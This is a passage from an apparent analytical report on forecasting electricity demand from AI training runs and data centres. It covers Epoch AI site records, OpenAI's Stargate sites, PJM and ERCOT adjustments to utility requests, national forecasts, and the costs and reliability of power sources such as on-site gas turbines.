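All these projections assume that developers keep increasing training compute at close to the recent rate. Critics point to models such as DeepSeek-V3, which matched or beat Meta's Llama 3 405B on standard tests with around a tenth of the training compute and needed only about 3 MW. EPRI replies that better methods have cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year for a decade, while total training compute kept growing. Developers have so far used the savings to train more capable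 models. Cost is a stronger constraint, because at this pace a single cluster could cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. EPRI expects that growth will almost certainly slow by the 2030s. Its model sets no limit on how much power utilities can deliver.

### Newer evidence from the largest sites

In September 2026, Campos and Cottier of Epoch AI reported that the record IT capacity of a single data centre had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. This means it grew by a factor of 2.3 a year, near the bottom of the range forecast in 2025. If the power needed for the largest training run grew at this rate from 80 MW, it would reach about 5 GW in early 2030.

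Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, which means it grows by a factor of about 3.3 each year. Dividing this by the growth in the record for site power implies that sites deliver around 40% more computing per watt each year, in line with the efficiency trend for leading chips. The two records are not fully independent, since Epoch AI sometimes calculates a site's power from its chips, but they show no sign that efficiency has stalled or suddenly accelerated.

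These records measure the capacity of whole sites, whereas the forecast concerns individual training runs. By late November 2026 the largest site was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with an estimated IT capacity of 1,246 MW, or about 1.7 GW for the whole facility at a peak PUE of 1.4. The forecast implies that the largest run at that date would need roughly 0.4 to 0.6 GW. Colossus 2 has far more capacity than that, but Epoch AI lists three companies as its users, and they might not use all of it for a single run. The capacity of individual sites has therefore kept ahead of what the forecast requires, so runs of that size are possible, but the records don't show that any have taken place.

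The outlook for 2028 is less clear. Doubling every ten months from Colossus 2's capacity would produce a site with more than 4 GW of IT capacity by the second quarter of 2028. The largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach about 2.3 GW by then. A larger site could still appear in time, because the ranking includes planned sites only once construction has started, and builders can now turn empty land into an operating data centre in under two years. Epoch AI also estimates that about 80% of its capacity figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, a margin wide enough to change the order of the leading sites.

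### Experiments, discarded models and inference

The 490 GWh in the worked example covers only the final run. Among the companies Ostrovsky compares, final runs took at most a quarter of research computing. If the developer's run also took a quarter, and the rest of its research ran on similar chips, its research and development would use about 2 TWh, including the final run.

Epoch AI estimated that training, experiments and inference each used about a third of the industry's power in 2025. Adding inference in that proportion brings the total to about 3 TWh. A company that did one such final run a year would therefore need an average of about 340 MW all year, although the run itself uses 200 MW for 100 days.

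The split between these uses is uncertain and varies by company. One report put OpenAI's projected spending for 2024 at $3 billion for training, $2 billion for inference and $1 billion for research computing. Google reported in 2022 that inference had used 60% of its machine-learning energy over three years, and researchers at Facebook reported that 70% of power went to inference, 20% to training and 10% to experiments. EPRI considers the Google and Facebook figures relatively outdated. It also cites a theoretical argument that training and inference should use similar amounts of computing, because a developer can improve its results by using more computing for either. Reasoning models and agents could still increase inference's share.

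A utility does not get 200 MW back when a training run ends, because the chips cost too much to leave idle. The operator moves them to another model, to experiments or to inference. Several developers also train models at the same time, and one forecast that EPRI cites puts the training compute for all models in 2030 at around five times that of the largest run.

### Spreading a run over several sites

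A developer that needs more power than any one location can supply can split the training run across several sites. The sites exchange data frequently to keep a shared set of model weights, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, up to date. Google has trained its Gemini models across data centres in several metropolitan areas and has reportedly built clusters whose sites are 15 to 50 miles apart. In principle, signals travel fast enough to connect sites thousands of miles apart.

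Splitting a training run across several sites reduces the power each site needs but not the total. Four equal sites could handle the run in the worked example with about 50 MW each. If waiting for data from the other sites cut utilisation from 40% to 36%, the total would rise from about 203 to 225 MW and each site would need 56 MW. The developer would also have to pay for fibre-optic links between the sites.

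The distance between sites determines which shortages the developer can avoid. Two campuses in the same county can have separate grid connections but may still depend on the same utility and power plants. Sites in different grid regions can also draw on different power plants.

A single site may not have enough power for training runs at the scale forecast for 2030. The largest US power plant has a capacity of about 7 GW, and Ostrovsky expects that training could require 10 GW by the end of the decade if trends continue. In October 2025 Sevilla and Troynikov of Epoch AI outlined a 10 GW run split across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometres. Each site would need about 830 MW on average, less than the largest sites now have. They still expected developers to build multi-gigawatt campuses before adopting this approach. Earlier in 2025 Anthropic had predicted that leading runs would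 need networked clusters drawing 5 GW by 2027, but it gave no concrete plan for building one.

A utility therefore cannot infer the size of a local project from a forecast of the largest training run's power demand. A 5 GW run might require one 5 GW grid connection or ten 500 MW connections. Inference is even easier to split across sites because it does not need large, tightly connected clusters.

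### From a 1 GW campus to annual consumption

Since a campus serves many jobs over its life, planners usually start from its equipment instead of from a particular run. For a campus with 1 GW of IT capacity, a PUE of 1.2 gives a maximum facility load of 1.2 GW. If the site draws on average 70% of that maximum (its load factor relative to capacity), the calculation is:

1 GW × 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84 GW on average

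0.84 GW × 8,760 hours ≈ 7.4 TWh a year

Epoch AI finds that large AI sites typically use 60–80% of their capacity on average. At those rates, with a PUE between 1.2 and 1.4, a campus with 1 GW of IT equipment could use 6.3 to 9.8 TWh a year. If the announced "1 GW" already includes cooling, a load factor of 0.7 gives 6.1 TWh.

These figures describe a finished campus, and the gap between announced and actual demand can be much larger during construction. Suppose the operator requests a 1.5 GW connection to leave room for expansion and fills a third of its halls in the first year. The utility records a request for 1.5 GW and news reports describe a 1 GW campus, but at the same PUE and load factor the site draws an average of 0.28 GW.

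Operators have reason to request more power than they expect to use, because a larger connection lets them expand later without a second application, which might take years. EPRI gives the example of Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, which has a planned capacity of about 2.2 GW. The campus should be able to support one massive training run, but Amazon may use it for smaller models or inference if runs of that size prove unnecessary.

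### OpenAI's Stargate sites

Stargate, a $500 billion programme involving OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the investment company SoftBank, shows how far announced capacity can exceed operating capacity. In September 2025 OpenAI announced five new sites with 7 gigawatts (GW) planned over three years, according to Axios' *OpenAI announces five new sites for Stargate data center project* (2025). By April 2026 the programme had seven US sites with over 9 GW planned, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimated that 0.3 GW was operating, about 3% of the planned capacity.

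| Site | Planned facility power | Operating in April 2026 | Projected completion | Main power source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | 0.3 GW | Late 2026 | On-site gas and grid |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | 0 | Late 2028 | On-site gas |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | 0 | Late 2028 | On-site gas |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | 0 | Late 2028 | Mostly its own supply |
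| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | 0 | Late 2028 | Grid |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | 0 | Late 2028 | Grid |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | 0 | Unknown | Grid |

Epoch AI corrected its estimate for Abilene to reach the 0.3 GW figure. It first reported 0.6 GW because it judged that four of the eight buildings were operational. Six days later it halved the figure, because a post by Oracle implied that only 200 MW of computing equipment was running. Satellite images can show a finished roof and cooling units, but not how many servers inside have power.

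Abilene's computing capacity grew in stages. Epoch AI recorded the equivalent of 130,000 H100s in September 2025 and 250,000 that December. Its figure for late May 2026 is 510,000, but Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that the third and fourth buildings, planned for March, were still not online in June. Cleanview, which tracks data-centre and power projects, also cites a report that problems with power and cooling equipment took the site offline for days at a time during its first winter. By November, Epoch AI estimated 824 MW of IT capacity, or about 1.15 GW including cooling, which is close to the full plan. At 60–80% of capacity, Abilene would draw an average of 0.7 to 0.9 GW.

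Other sites have moved more slowly than the announcements suggested. In September 2025 OpenAI said that Milam County and Lordstown could together reach 1.5 GW within 18 months, or by about March 2027. Epoch AI projects that Milam County will not be complete until late 2028, and in April 2026 it could see no large-scale data-centre construction at Lordstown. New Mexico's Land Office blocked a gas pipeline for the site in that state in March 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* still listed that project as under construction in September.

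Plans also move between companies. OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but decided to put that capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW project. Someone adding up press releases could count the same 900 MW three times, as OpenAI's expansion, as its replacement at another site and as Microsoft's new campus.

Sites also report power in different ways. For the New Mexico site, Epoch AI lists a planned IT capacity of 1.75 GW and a facility capacity of 2.2 GW, while Cleanview describes 2.45 GW of on-site fuel cells. For the Shackelford County site, the developer reports 1.4 GW of IT capacity, which Epoch AI converts to 2 GW for the whole site because of the hot Texas summer and the type of cooling. The two sites account for 4.2 GW of Stargate's planned total. Both are meant to generate their own power, so much of that demand may never reach the public grid.

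OpenAI has continued to announce capacity much faster than its partners can build it. In August 2026 it leased a 10 GW campus from SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). A month later, *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reported that both companies were looking for sites of 20–30 MW to meet immediate demand while the gigawatt projects were still under construction. The 200 MW training run in the worked example would need seven to ten sites of that size.

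## Forecasting data-centre demand for a country or a grid region

A forecaster for a whole country or grid region has to add up hundreds of sites like Stargate's, some of which will open late, shrink or move to another state. Public forecasts use four main methods. Analysts can count the equipment manufacturers ship, model data centres as one part of the energy system, weight planned projects by their chance of completion, or add up the power that customers request from utilities.

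### Counting equipment

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory calculates data centres' electricity consumption from the installed stock of machines, their average power and PUE. To forecast consumption, its researchers also need estimates of future shipments, which they take from market research on chip makers' production plans. In a December 2024 report to Congress, the laboratory projected that US data centres would use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028. The range reflects different assumptions about how many AI servers manufacturers will ship, how heavily the servers will run and how operators will cool them.

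A chip can be installed in only one place at a time, so this method avoids the duplicates that inflate lists of projects. Its main weakness is that it relies on average power, which hardly anyone has measured. Production plans also reach only a few years ahead, three to five for computing hardware according to EPRI. Shipment data don't show which county the machines will go to, so a utility can't use them to plan a substation.

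### Modelling the energy system

The IEA places data centres in a model of the world's energy system, alongside industry, transport and buildings. Its analysts estimate how much electricity installed and expected servers will use, and the model then calculates which power plants could supply it under current policies and fuel prices. In the main projection, data centres' worldwide electricity consumption rises from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030.

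That is growth of about 14% a year, compared with 17% in 2025. If consumption kept growing at 17%, it would reach about 1,060 TWh in 2030, so the IEA's projection includes a modest slowdown. For the United States, the agency's 2025 report projected 426 TWh in 2030. The model is useful for questions about fuel, emissions and national supply, but too coarse to show where a particular grid will run short.

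### Weighting a list of projects

EPRI works from lists of data centres that are operating, under construction or planned in each state. It groups the unfinished projects by stage and assumes that a certain share of each group will be operating by 2030:

| Scenario | Under construction | Advanced planning | Early planning | Share of US electricity in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Most | 25% | None | 9% |
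| Medium | All | 75% | 10% | 13% |
| High | All | All | 30% | 17% |

The percentages are assumptions, and EPRI presents the results as scenarios and does not give a single best forecast. Depending on the scenario, total US electricity demand grows by 2% to 3.6% a year, compared with 0.8% a year from 2019 to 2024.

A forecast built on projects rises and falls with developers' optimism. EPRI's 2026 range is about 60% higher than the one it published in 2024, mainly because companies announced and started so many projects in the 18 months before the update. The forecast's assumed completion rates have to account for any speculative projects, and nobody yet knows how many projects from the current boom will be finished.

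Forecast consumption also depends on how much of their capacity data centres are assumed to use. Blanford and colleagues put IT capacity at 56 to 132 GW in 2030. Pairing the low figure with EPRI's 380 TWh and the high figure with its 790 TWh implies that data centres' average power draw, including cooling, will equal 68–77% of their IT capacity. The same calculation gives 50–58% for 2024. Some increase is plausible because AI sites use more of their capacity than ordinary ones. But at the 2024 percentages, the High scenario would come to about 580–670 TWh instead of 790.

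### Why the US figures are not rival estimates

| Forecast | Year | TWh | Average draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent consumption | 2024 | About 180 | 21 GW |
| Berkeley Lab, December 2024 | 2028 | 325–580 | 37–66 GW |
| IEA, 2025 | 2030 | 426 | 49 GW |
| EPRI, February 2026 | 2030 | About 380–790 | 43–90 GW |

EPRI's upper figure is much higher than Berkeley Lab's, but it is for 2030 rather than 2028. If the growth rates that Berkeley Lab projects from 2024 continued to 2030, its range of 325–580 TWh would become roughly 440–1,040 TWh, and the upper end would be well above EPRI's. Blanford and colleagues consider the two ranges roughly consistent through 2028. EPRI's figures also include cryptocurrency mining, which the IEA's exclude.

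The forecasts also rest on different assumptions. Berkeley Lab's range depends on how much equipment manufacturers ship and how operators run it. EPRI's depends on how many building projects are finished. The IEA's 426 TWh comes from a single scenario with one set of policies and plans. None of these organisations attached a probability to its figures, so the middle of a range is not necessarily the most likely result, and an average of the three would have no clear meaning.

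A national total can also hide large local differences. EPRI expects data centres to use roughly 40–60% of Virginia's electricity by 2030. In its Medium scenario, their share also passes 20% in seven other states: Arizona, Indiana, Iowa, Nebraska, Nevada, Oregon and Wyoming.

Grid operators also need to forecast demand in the hour when the system is under most strain. Modo Energy, an energy-data company, points out in its analysis of PJM that data centres add proportionally more to annual consumption than to the summer peak because they run day and night. Converting a forecast in terawatt-hours into a peak forecast therefore requires assumptions about when the power is used.

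### From requests to expected demand: an example

Suppose two neighbouring utilities have received four requests, and a regional planner wants to know the demand in 2030. Project A is under construction. B and C are in advanced planning, but they come from the same customer, who will build at only one of the two sites. D is in early planning. The planner uses the completion rates from EPRI's Medium scenario and estimates how much of its final capacity each project will have filled by 2030:

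| Project | Requested | Chance of completion | Filled by 2030 | Expected capacity in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 MW | 100% | All | 300 MW |
| B | 400 MW | 75% | Two-thirds | 200 MW |
| C (same customer as B) | 400 MW | Counted under B | – | 0 |
| D | 600 MW | 10% | One-third | 20 MW |
| Total | 1,700 MW | | | 520 MW |

Customers also tend to use less than they request. If the sites peak at 70% of their capacity, the expected peak is 364 MW, about a fifth of the total requested. With a load factor of 85%, the projects would use 2.7 TWh a year. A planner who missed that B and C were the same project would forecast a peak of 504 MW, which is 38% too high.

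Removing the duplicate gives the right total for the region but doesn't show where the demand will appear. If the customer is equally likely to choose either site, each utility has a 37.5% chance of having to serve a 400 MW project, and must decide whether to build a substation for the full load or not build one at all.

Expected values work best when a region has many projects that succeed or fail independently, but data-centre projects depend on the same few AI companies, the same chip supply and the same investors. If spending on AI fell sharply, many projects would fail together, and actual demand would be far below the weighted total.

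### How PJM and ERCOT adjust utilities' requests

Real lists of connection requests are much longer. In June 2026, Dominion Energy (2026) reported about 70 GW of large-load requests in its area, nearly three times the area's record demand, and said another 2–3 GW was arriving each month. About 25 GW of the 70 GW had projected connection dates through 2031.

PJM keeps no queue of its own for large loads. Each July it asks utilities for their forecasts of large new customers, and it publishes its own forecast the following January. For the 2026 edition, PJM's Molly Mooney set out the adjustments in *Load Adjustment Requests Summary for 2026 Load Forecast* (Mooney, 2025):

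1. **Sort the projects by commitment.** PJM treats a project as firm if the customer has signed a commitment to pay for construction or take electric service. Only firm projects can affect the capacity auctions.
2. **Slow the ramp-up.** PJM assumes that a data centre needs at least 36 months from opening to reach full demand.
3. **Reduce the requested capacity.** PJM counts 70% of it, unless the utility can support another figure.
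4. **Remove overlaps.** PJM leaves out some factories, such as a battery plant near Chicago, because its economic forecast already covers industrial growth.
5. **Discount the rest.** For most utilities, PJM sets projects without a firm commitment to zero before 2030 and halves them from 2030. It often cuts them again to fit national projections.

In the example, if only A is firm and it has already filled up, PJM's rules would give 210 MW before 2030. For 2030 they would give about 373 MW before any national adjustment. This is close to the 364 MW from EPRI's completion rates only because PJM's uniform 50% is lower than EPRI's 75% for B and far higher than its 10% for D, and these differences roughly offset each other.

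PJM makes exceptions for utilities with good records. It counts all of Dominion's forecast as firm because Dominion bases its ramp-up and usage rates on past demand, and the forecast does not exceed the capacity customers have already contracted for. American Electric Power (AEP), which serves much of Ohio, had already cut its uncommitted requests by more than half, and PJM accepted its figure.

The main weakness of adding up requests is double counting, because one developer can approach several utilities while looking for a site. The Altoona Mirror (2026) calls these duplicate requests "ghost projects". PJM removes many of them by requiring signed commitments. For the 2027 forecast, it also told utilities to ask their customers whether they had made the same request elsewhere (PJM, 2026). This helps only if the customers answer accurately.

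ERCOT, the grid operator for most of Texas, faces the same problem on a larger scale. In April 2025, figures from its utilities implied a peak demand of 218 GW in 2031, compared with a record of about 85 GW. ERCOT reduced this to 145 GW, partly by assuming later start dates for projects and partly by counting data centres at about half the power they had requested, based on what earlier ones had used. Using ERCOT's ratio instead of PJM's 70% in the example would lower the expected peak from 364 to 260 MW. A 2025 Texas law requires large customers to disclose duplicate requests within the state.

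### Checking the requests against demand for AI

PJM also compares its total with outside forecasts. In November 2025 its staff concluded that those forecasts supported up to about 30 GW of data-centre growth in its region between 2025 and 2030. The staff estimated that the region had about 40% of US data centres. If that share stayed constant, 30 GW of growth in PJM would mean 75 GW nationally.

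For the 2027 forecast, PJM hired the consulting firm Charles River Associates to make an independent estimate. In August, Stover and Patria (2026) presented a draft method that starts with the number of people using AI, an earlier step than any of the other methods start from. They assume that AI adoption follows the same S-shaped curve as internet adoption, but faster, and that use per person grows in line with mobile data traffic. They convert the resulting computing demand into a number of chips, assume 700 watts for each, and add 84% for the rest of the server and 10% for cooling and electrical losses. The total is about 1.4 kW per chip, the same as in the worked training run.

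The consultants then limit the growth by the supply of power, chips and materials. In each year:

demand = the lower of last year's demand and last year's limit × (1 + growth rate)

Suppose demand is 100 GW, the supply limit is 90 GW and the growth rate is 10%. Demand in the following year is then 99 GW instead of 110 GW, because the growth rate is applied to the 90 GW that was supplied. The consultants assume that companies partly give up the demand they could not meet, through more efficient software or slower adoption. A shortage can therefore lower forecast demand permanently, because later construction doesn't restore the original path.

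The consultants then use a separate list of projects to determine where and when the demand appears. They delay, move or drop projects if the list contains more demand than the total allows. They also distinguish true duplicates from several sites that one developer is keeping open as options.

In the draft, unconstrained national demand grows 17% a year until 2032 and 3% a year afterwards. Two assumptions behind this look weak and could make the forecast too low. First, the consultants expect growth in the computing used to train a model to slow to 7.5% a year by 2030, because developers will run out of public text. In the forecast that Epoch AI prepared for EPRI, the computing used for the largest training run grows about fourfold a year until then. Second, the draft uses mobile traffic as a guide to AI use. It is a poor guide because an agent can use hundreds of times as much energy as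 a short answer without its user spending any more time on the phone.

### How the forecasts have moved

Grid Strategies, a US consulting firm, adds up the five-year forecasts of utilities and grid operators across the country. Its total for expected growth in peak demand rose from 24 GW in 2022 to 166 GW in November 2025. Data centres made up about 90 GW of the 2025 figure. Analysts who follow the supply of chips expected data-centre demand to grow by only about 65 GW by 2030, so Grid Strategies concluded that utilities had probably overestimated it by about 25 GW.

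PJM's forecasts were at first far too low. *PJM trims projections of AI-driven electricity demand* (Behr, 2026) reports that PJM forecast in 2021 that summer peaks would grow by 0.3% a year, and in January 2026 that they would grow by 3.6% a year. According to the financial-data company FactSet, PJM raised its estimate of the 2030 peak from 158 GW in 2023 to 183 GW in 2026.

The January 2026 forecast also reduced the near-term figures for the first time in this period of rapid growth. PJM cut its estimate by about 2,500 MW for summer 2026 and by about 4,400 MW, or 2.6%, for 2028. A comparison of the two forecasts (PJM, 2026) shows a cut of about 4,600 MW for 2029 but only 0.9% for 2031. It also shows faster growth over 20 years, at 2.4% a year instead of 2.0%.

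This pattern is partly a result of PJM's rules, which exclude uncommitted projects before 2030 and count half of their demand from then on. Demand removed from the forecast for 2029 can therefore reappear in 2030 even if the projects have not changed. Besides data centres, PJM (2026) cites weaker assumptions for electric vehicles and the economy as causes of the reduction. The Altoona Mirror attributes a 0.7% reduction in the summer peak to large loads, 0.5% to the economy and 0.1% to electric vehicles.

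PJM also revised its forecasts for some areas in opposite directions, which the regional total doesn't show. Utility Dive, a trade publication, reported that PJM had cut its 2031 forecast for AEP's area by 3.7 GW, or 10.4%. In the same revision, PJM raised expected ten-year growth around Chicago from 1.6% to 3.9% a year. A local substation can serve only its own area, while a power plant can serve either one if the lines between them have spare capacity.

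Little metered evidence is available to check these forecasts. In its May 2026 accuracy report, PJM (2026) compared the large-load demand forecast for July 2025 with what utilities recorded. In the four areas with published figures, the forecast totalled 7,566 MW and the actual peak 8,167 MW, so the forecast was about 7% too low. In Dominion's area, it was about 11% too low.

This is good evidence that existing demand is real, but it tests a forecast made only months ahead, when most of the buildings were already running. The evidence also comes mainly from Virginia. Dominion's area accounted for 68% of PJM's recorded large-load demand in July 2025, and PJM expects that share to fall to 36% by 2030. Much of the expected growth is in areas such as eastern Pennsylvania, where PJM has no historical data on large loads and relies on its standard assumptions.

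### From 6,800 MW to as little as 630 MW

By the summer of 2026 some utilities were cutting their own lists of expected data-centre demand. Exelon, which owns utilities in Chicago, Philadelphia, Baltimore and other areas, reduced the demand it classed as "high probability" by 40% to 11 GW (Howland, 2026, *Exelon ‘high probability’ data center load falls 40%*). That implies an earlier figure of about 18 GW. Exelon's finance chief said the drop occurred because customers now have to sign agreements for transmission service, which removed speculative projects.

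Such cuts could nearly eliminate a large purchase of generating capacity. PJM's auction for the year starting in June 2028 fell 6,831 MW short of its target, and PJM planned a special purchase to fill the gap. In early November, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said the purchase might shrink to as little as 630 MW because utilities had lowered their forecasts (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*).

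The filings behind that estimate are most likely those that 12 utilities presented to PJM on 29 September for its 2027 forecast. The utilities included Dominion, AEP, Exelon, FirstEnergy and PPL. On the same day, federal regulators suspended the purchase for five months, which gave PJM time to use newer figures.

The 630 MW figure is the analysts', and PJM has not adopted it. When PJM (2026) announced the amended plan on 29 October, it still described a gap of about 6,800 MW but said it would recalculate that figure. Utilities will report their large loads again before bidding opens on 1 March 2027, and PJM will set the final amount on 28 April. PJM will also subtract any capacity that data centres buy privately before then.

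The purchase is very sensitive to the demand forecast because it covers only the difference between two large numbers. PJM's forecast peak for summer 2028 is about 165 GW. If demand forecasts account for the purchase's whole fall from 6,831 to 630 MW, a cut of less than 4% in the forecast peak would reduce the purchase by more than 90%. Even a good forecast of total demand can therefore give a poor estimate of how much new capacity to buy.

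### Can efficiency keep demand flat again?

The growth of the internet did not cause the surge in electricity use that many forecasters expected in the 2010s. Masanet and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2020 that the amount of computing done in the world's data centres rose by about 550% between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use rose by only about 6%. Chips became more efficient, and companies moved work from small server rooms to large, efficient data centres, ran several jobs on each machine and used less energy for cooling.

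Some of these savings can't be repeated. A data centre that lowers its PUE from 2.0 to 1.2 cuts its electricity use by 40% for the same computing. AI data centres in the United States already average about 1.145, so eliminating all cooling and electrical losses would save at most another 13%. Much of the move out of small server rooms has also already happened.

The argument is weaker for computing itself, because chips and software are still improving quickly. Operators may also be able to use their inference servers more fully, since many sit idle outside the busiest hours.

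The biggest change is in how fast demand grows. An increase of 550% over eight years is about 26% a year, which a 40% annual gain in efficiency, like that of today's AI chips, would more than offset. But in 2025, electricity use in AI-focused data centres grew by 50%. If their machines became 40% more efficient on average, the amount of computing roughly doubled. The average gain was probably smaller because older machines stay in use, but demand still grew much faster than hardware improved.

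EPRI expects that efficiency gains may not fully offset growth in computing demand in the near term, and the evidence from 2025 supports this view. That evidence doesn't rule out slower growth in electricity demand in the 2030s. For that to happen, growth in computing demand would have to slow to roughly the rate at which efficiency improves, as it did in the 2010s. None of the methods above can predict when it will.

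### What each kind of error costs

If a forecast is too high, customers can pay for power plants and lines that nobody needs. In its special purchase, for example, PJM is willing to pay an average of up to $555 per MW per day under contracts of up to 15 years. At that price, 6,831 MW would cost about $1.4 billion a year, and 630 MW about $130 million.

A high forecast can also raise prices before anyone builds anything, because PJM uses it to decide how much capacity to buy at auction. In November 2026, state consumer advocates and PJM's independent market monitor asked PJM to delay its December auction until it had removed data centres from the forecast, warning that customers could otherwise face billions of dollars in unnecessary costs (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

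If a forecast is too low, the region may not have enough power plants in time, since they take longer to build than data centres. PJM plans its supply so that shortages cause outages on no more than about one day in ten years. In the worst case of a study for Pennsylvania's utility regulator, such outages would occur on more than 13 days a year (DiGangi, 2026, *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues*). That case assumes that data centres connect even if supply falls far behind. In practice, a grid operator could delay their connections or cut their power first, and the data centres would then bear some of the consequences of the low forecast.

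## Choosing where the electricity will come from

The operator of a planned data centre has to find a source of power while still choosing a site, before regional forecasts settle. It can buy from the local utility, sign a power purchase agreement, generate its own power from gas, back a nuclear plant, or combine solar panels with batteries. Large operators usually use several of these. The IEA expects renewables to generate more than a third of the electricity for the world's data centres in 2030, natural gas around 30%, coal (mainly in China) about 20%, and nuclear about 12%.

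### What each option costs and how long it takes

Analysts usually compare power plants by levelised cost, the price per megawatt-hour (MWh) that would cover construction, fuel, maintenance and investors' returns over a plant's life. Most of the costs below exclude subsidies and come from *Levelized Cost of Energy+* (2026), an annual survey by the investment bank Lazard.

| Option | Time to power | Cost per MWh | Reliability | Main drawback |
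|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility supply | Up to 5–10 years for a connection in many places | From $60 in the cheapest US states | About 99.9% or better | The wait |
| Power purchase agreement for new wind or solar | Same wait, because the site still needs the grid | $37–99 | That of the grid | The plant may be far away or idle when the site needs power |
| On-site gas | Months with turbines in hand, five years or more for new orders | Above grid prices; $180–220 with less reliable turbines | High only with 30–70% spare capacity | Fuel cost, air pollution |
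| Restarted nuclear plant | About three years | About $71 | Steady day and night | Very few suitable plants |
| Existing nuclear plant | Already running | Negotiated | Steady day and night | Adds no new power |
| New small reactors | Around 2030 or later | About $214 | Unproven | No operating record |
| Solar with batteries | Shorter than for new gas or nuclear | $61–156 | A few hours of storage | Needs backup for long dull spells |

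These costs are a poor guide to choosing a plant. *Levelized Costs of New Generation Resources in the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), from the US government's energy statistics agency, EIA, warns that comparing technologies directly on this basis is misleading. A megawatt-hour from a solar farm at noon and one from a gas plant on a winter evening can have the same levelised cost, but a data centre needs electricity at both times.

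The $60 per MWh for utility supply is what large industrial customers pay in states such as Louisiana and Texas, according to the IEA. It reflects a grid full of older plants. Lazard estimates that running a plant whose construction is already paid off costs $31 to $87 per MWh, depending on the type. Power from a new combined-cycle gas plant, an efficient type that also uses its exhaust heat, costs $51 to $129, or about $107 at builders' recent quotes for projects due after 2028. If a utility has to build new plants for a data centre, the extra power can cost well over $60, whatever the customer pays.

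Solar power is cheap at noon and becomes less valuable as more capacity is built. In Texas, peak solar output rose from 4 to 29.8 GW between December 2020 and September 2025. Over roughly the same years, the price of power at 1 pm fell from 93% to 39% of the price in the day's most expensive hour, according to Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*. Batteries move some of that output into the evening. The IEA finds that a mix of wind, solar and batteries can match up to 80% of a data centre's demand hour by hour at about the same cost as contracts that match demand only over a whole year. Matching close to 100% costs more because the operator has to buy storage it seldom uses.

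Nuclear power suits a load that runs day and night, but restarting a closed plant costs much less than building a new one. Lazard estimates the cost of a restart at $71, based on the three US plants whose owners have announced one, and federal tax credits could lower it to about $39. For small reactors, which manufacturers hope to build largely in factories, the credits would lower the cost only from $214 to $180, and Lazard calls its small-reactor figure highly illustrative. A large new reactor costs $175 to $255, judging by the two most recently completed in the United States.

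### Why operators pay for speed

The campus from the earlier example, with 1 GW of IT capacity, uses 7.4 TWh a year, which costs about $0.44 billion at $60 per MWh. Epoch AI estimates that a campus of this size, full of Nvidia's GB200 systems, costs its owner about $8.5 billion a year. The estimate spreads the price of servers and buildings over their working lives, adds the cost of the money tied up in them, and includes about $0.6 billion for electricity at an average US industrial price of $83 per MWh. The remaining costs, mostly chips and buildings, come to about $7.9 billion a year, 18 times the electricity bill at $60 per MWh.

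If the campus is finished but has no power for six months, its owner spends about $4 billion on equipment it can't use. The loss depends on how long the chips stay useful. If they last only three years, Epoch AI's yearly total rises to about $13 billion and the six-month loss to about $6.2 billion. If they last seven years, the total falls to $7 billion and the loss to about $3.2 billion.

Suppose the owner could avoid the delay by paying $200 per MWh for on-site gas power. The extra $140 per MWh would add about $1 billion a year to the bill, so the owner could pay it for almost four years before spending the $4 billion. By the same reasoning, the owner could afford even power from a small reactor at $214 per MWh. The main obstacle is that the first small reactors are not due until around 2030.

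The $4 billion figure applies only if the chips are already on site. An owner who learns of the delay early enough can order them later and perhaps get a better model. The owner then loses only the profit from six months of computing, which is hard for outsiders to estimate.

*The economics behind data center growth* (2025), by the consultancy Charles River Associates (CRA), puts a much lower value on speed. It estimates that an operator would pay almost 25% more for energy to open a year sooner, which is only about $15 on a price of $60. The gap between the estimates comes largely from the cost of chips. CRA assumes a capital cost of $12 million per megawatt, plus $1 million a year to keep the technology current. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives $44 million per megawatt of server power, of which $30 million is IT hardware. CRA's figure is close to the remaining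 $14 million, so its 25% probably applies better to an ordinary data centre than to one full of AI chips.

### Why on-site gas needs spare turbines

Data centres typically aim to have power for at least 99.999% of the year, which allows about five minutes without it. In rich countries with weaker grids, customers can lose power for 5 to 10 hours a year, and data centres cover those hours with batteries and backup generators. A single gas turbine is far less reliable than the grid. According to the IEA, turbines are available for only 85% to 95% of the year, because they break down and need maintenance.

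An operator can make up for this by installing more turbines than it needs. Suppose a site has a constant load of 1 GW and uses turbines of 100 MW, each available 95% of the time and failing independently of the others. With exactly ten turbines, all ten would be running only about 60% of the time (0.95^10). Adding spares reduces the shortfall quickly:

| Turbines | Capacity | Time per year with less than 1 GW available |
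|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 GW | 3,500 hours |
| 12 | 1.2 GW | 170 hours |
| 13 | 1.3 GW | 27 hours |
| 14 | 1.4 GW | 4 hours |
| 16 | 1.6 GW | 3 minutes |

The IEA similarly estimates in its own analysis that a 1 GW data centre needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines, or more. Less reliable turbines need more spares, so if they are available 85% of the time instead of 95%, the required capacity rises by another 25–45%.

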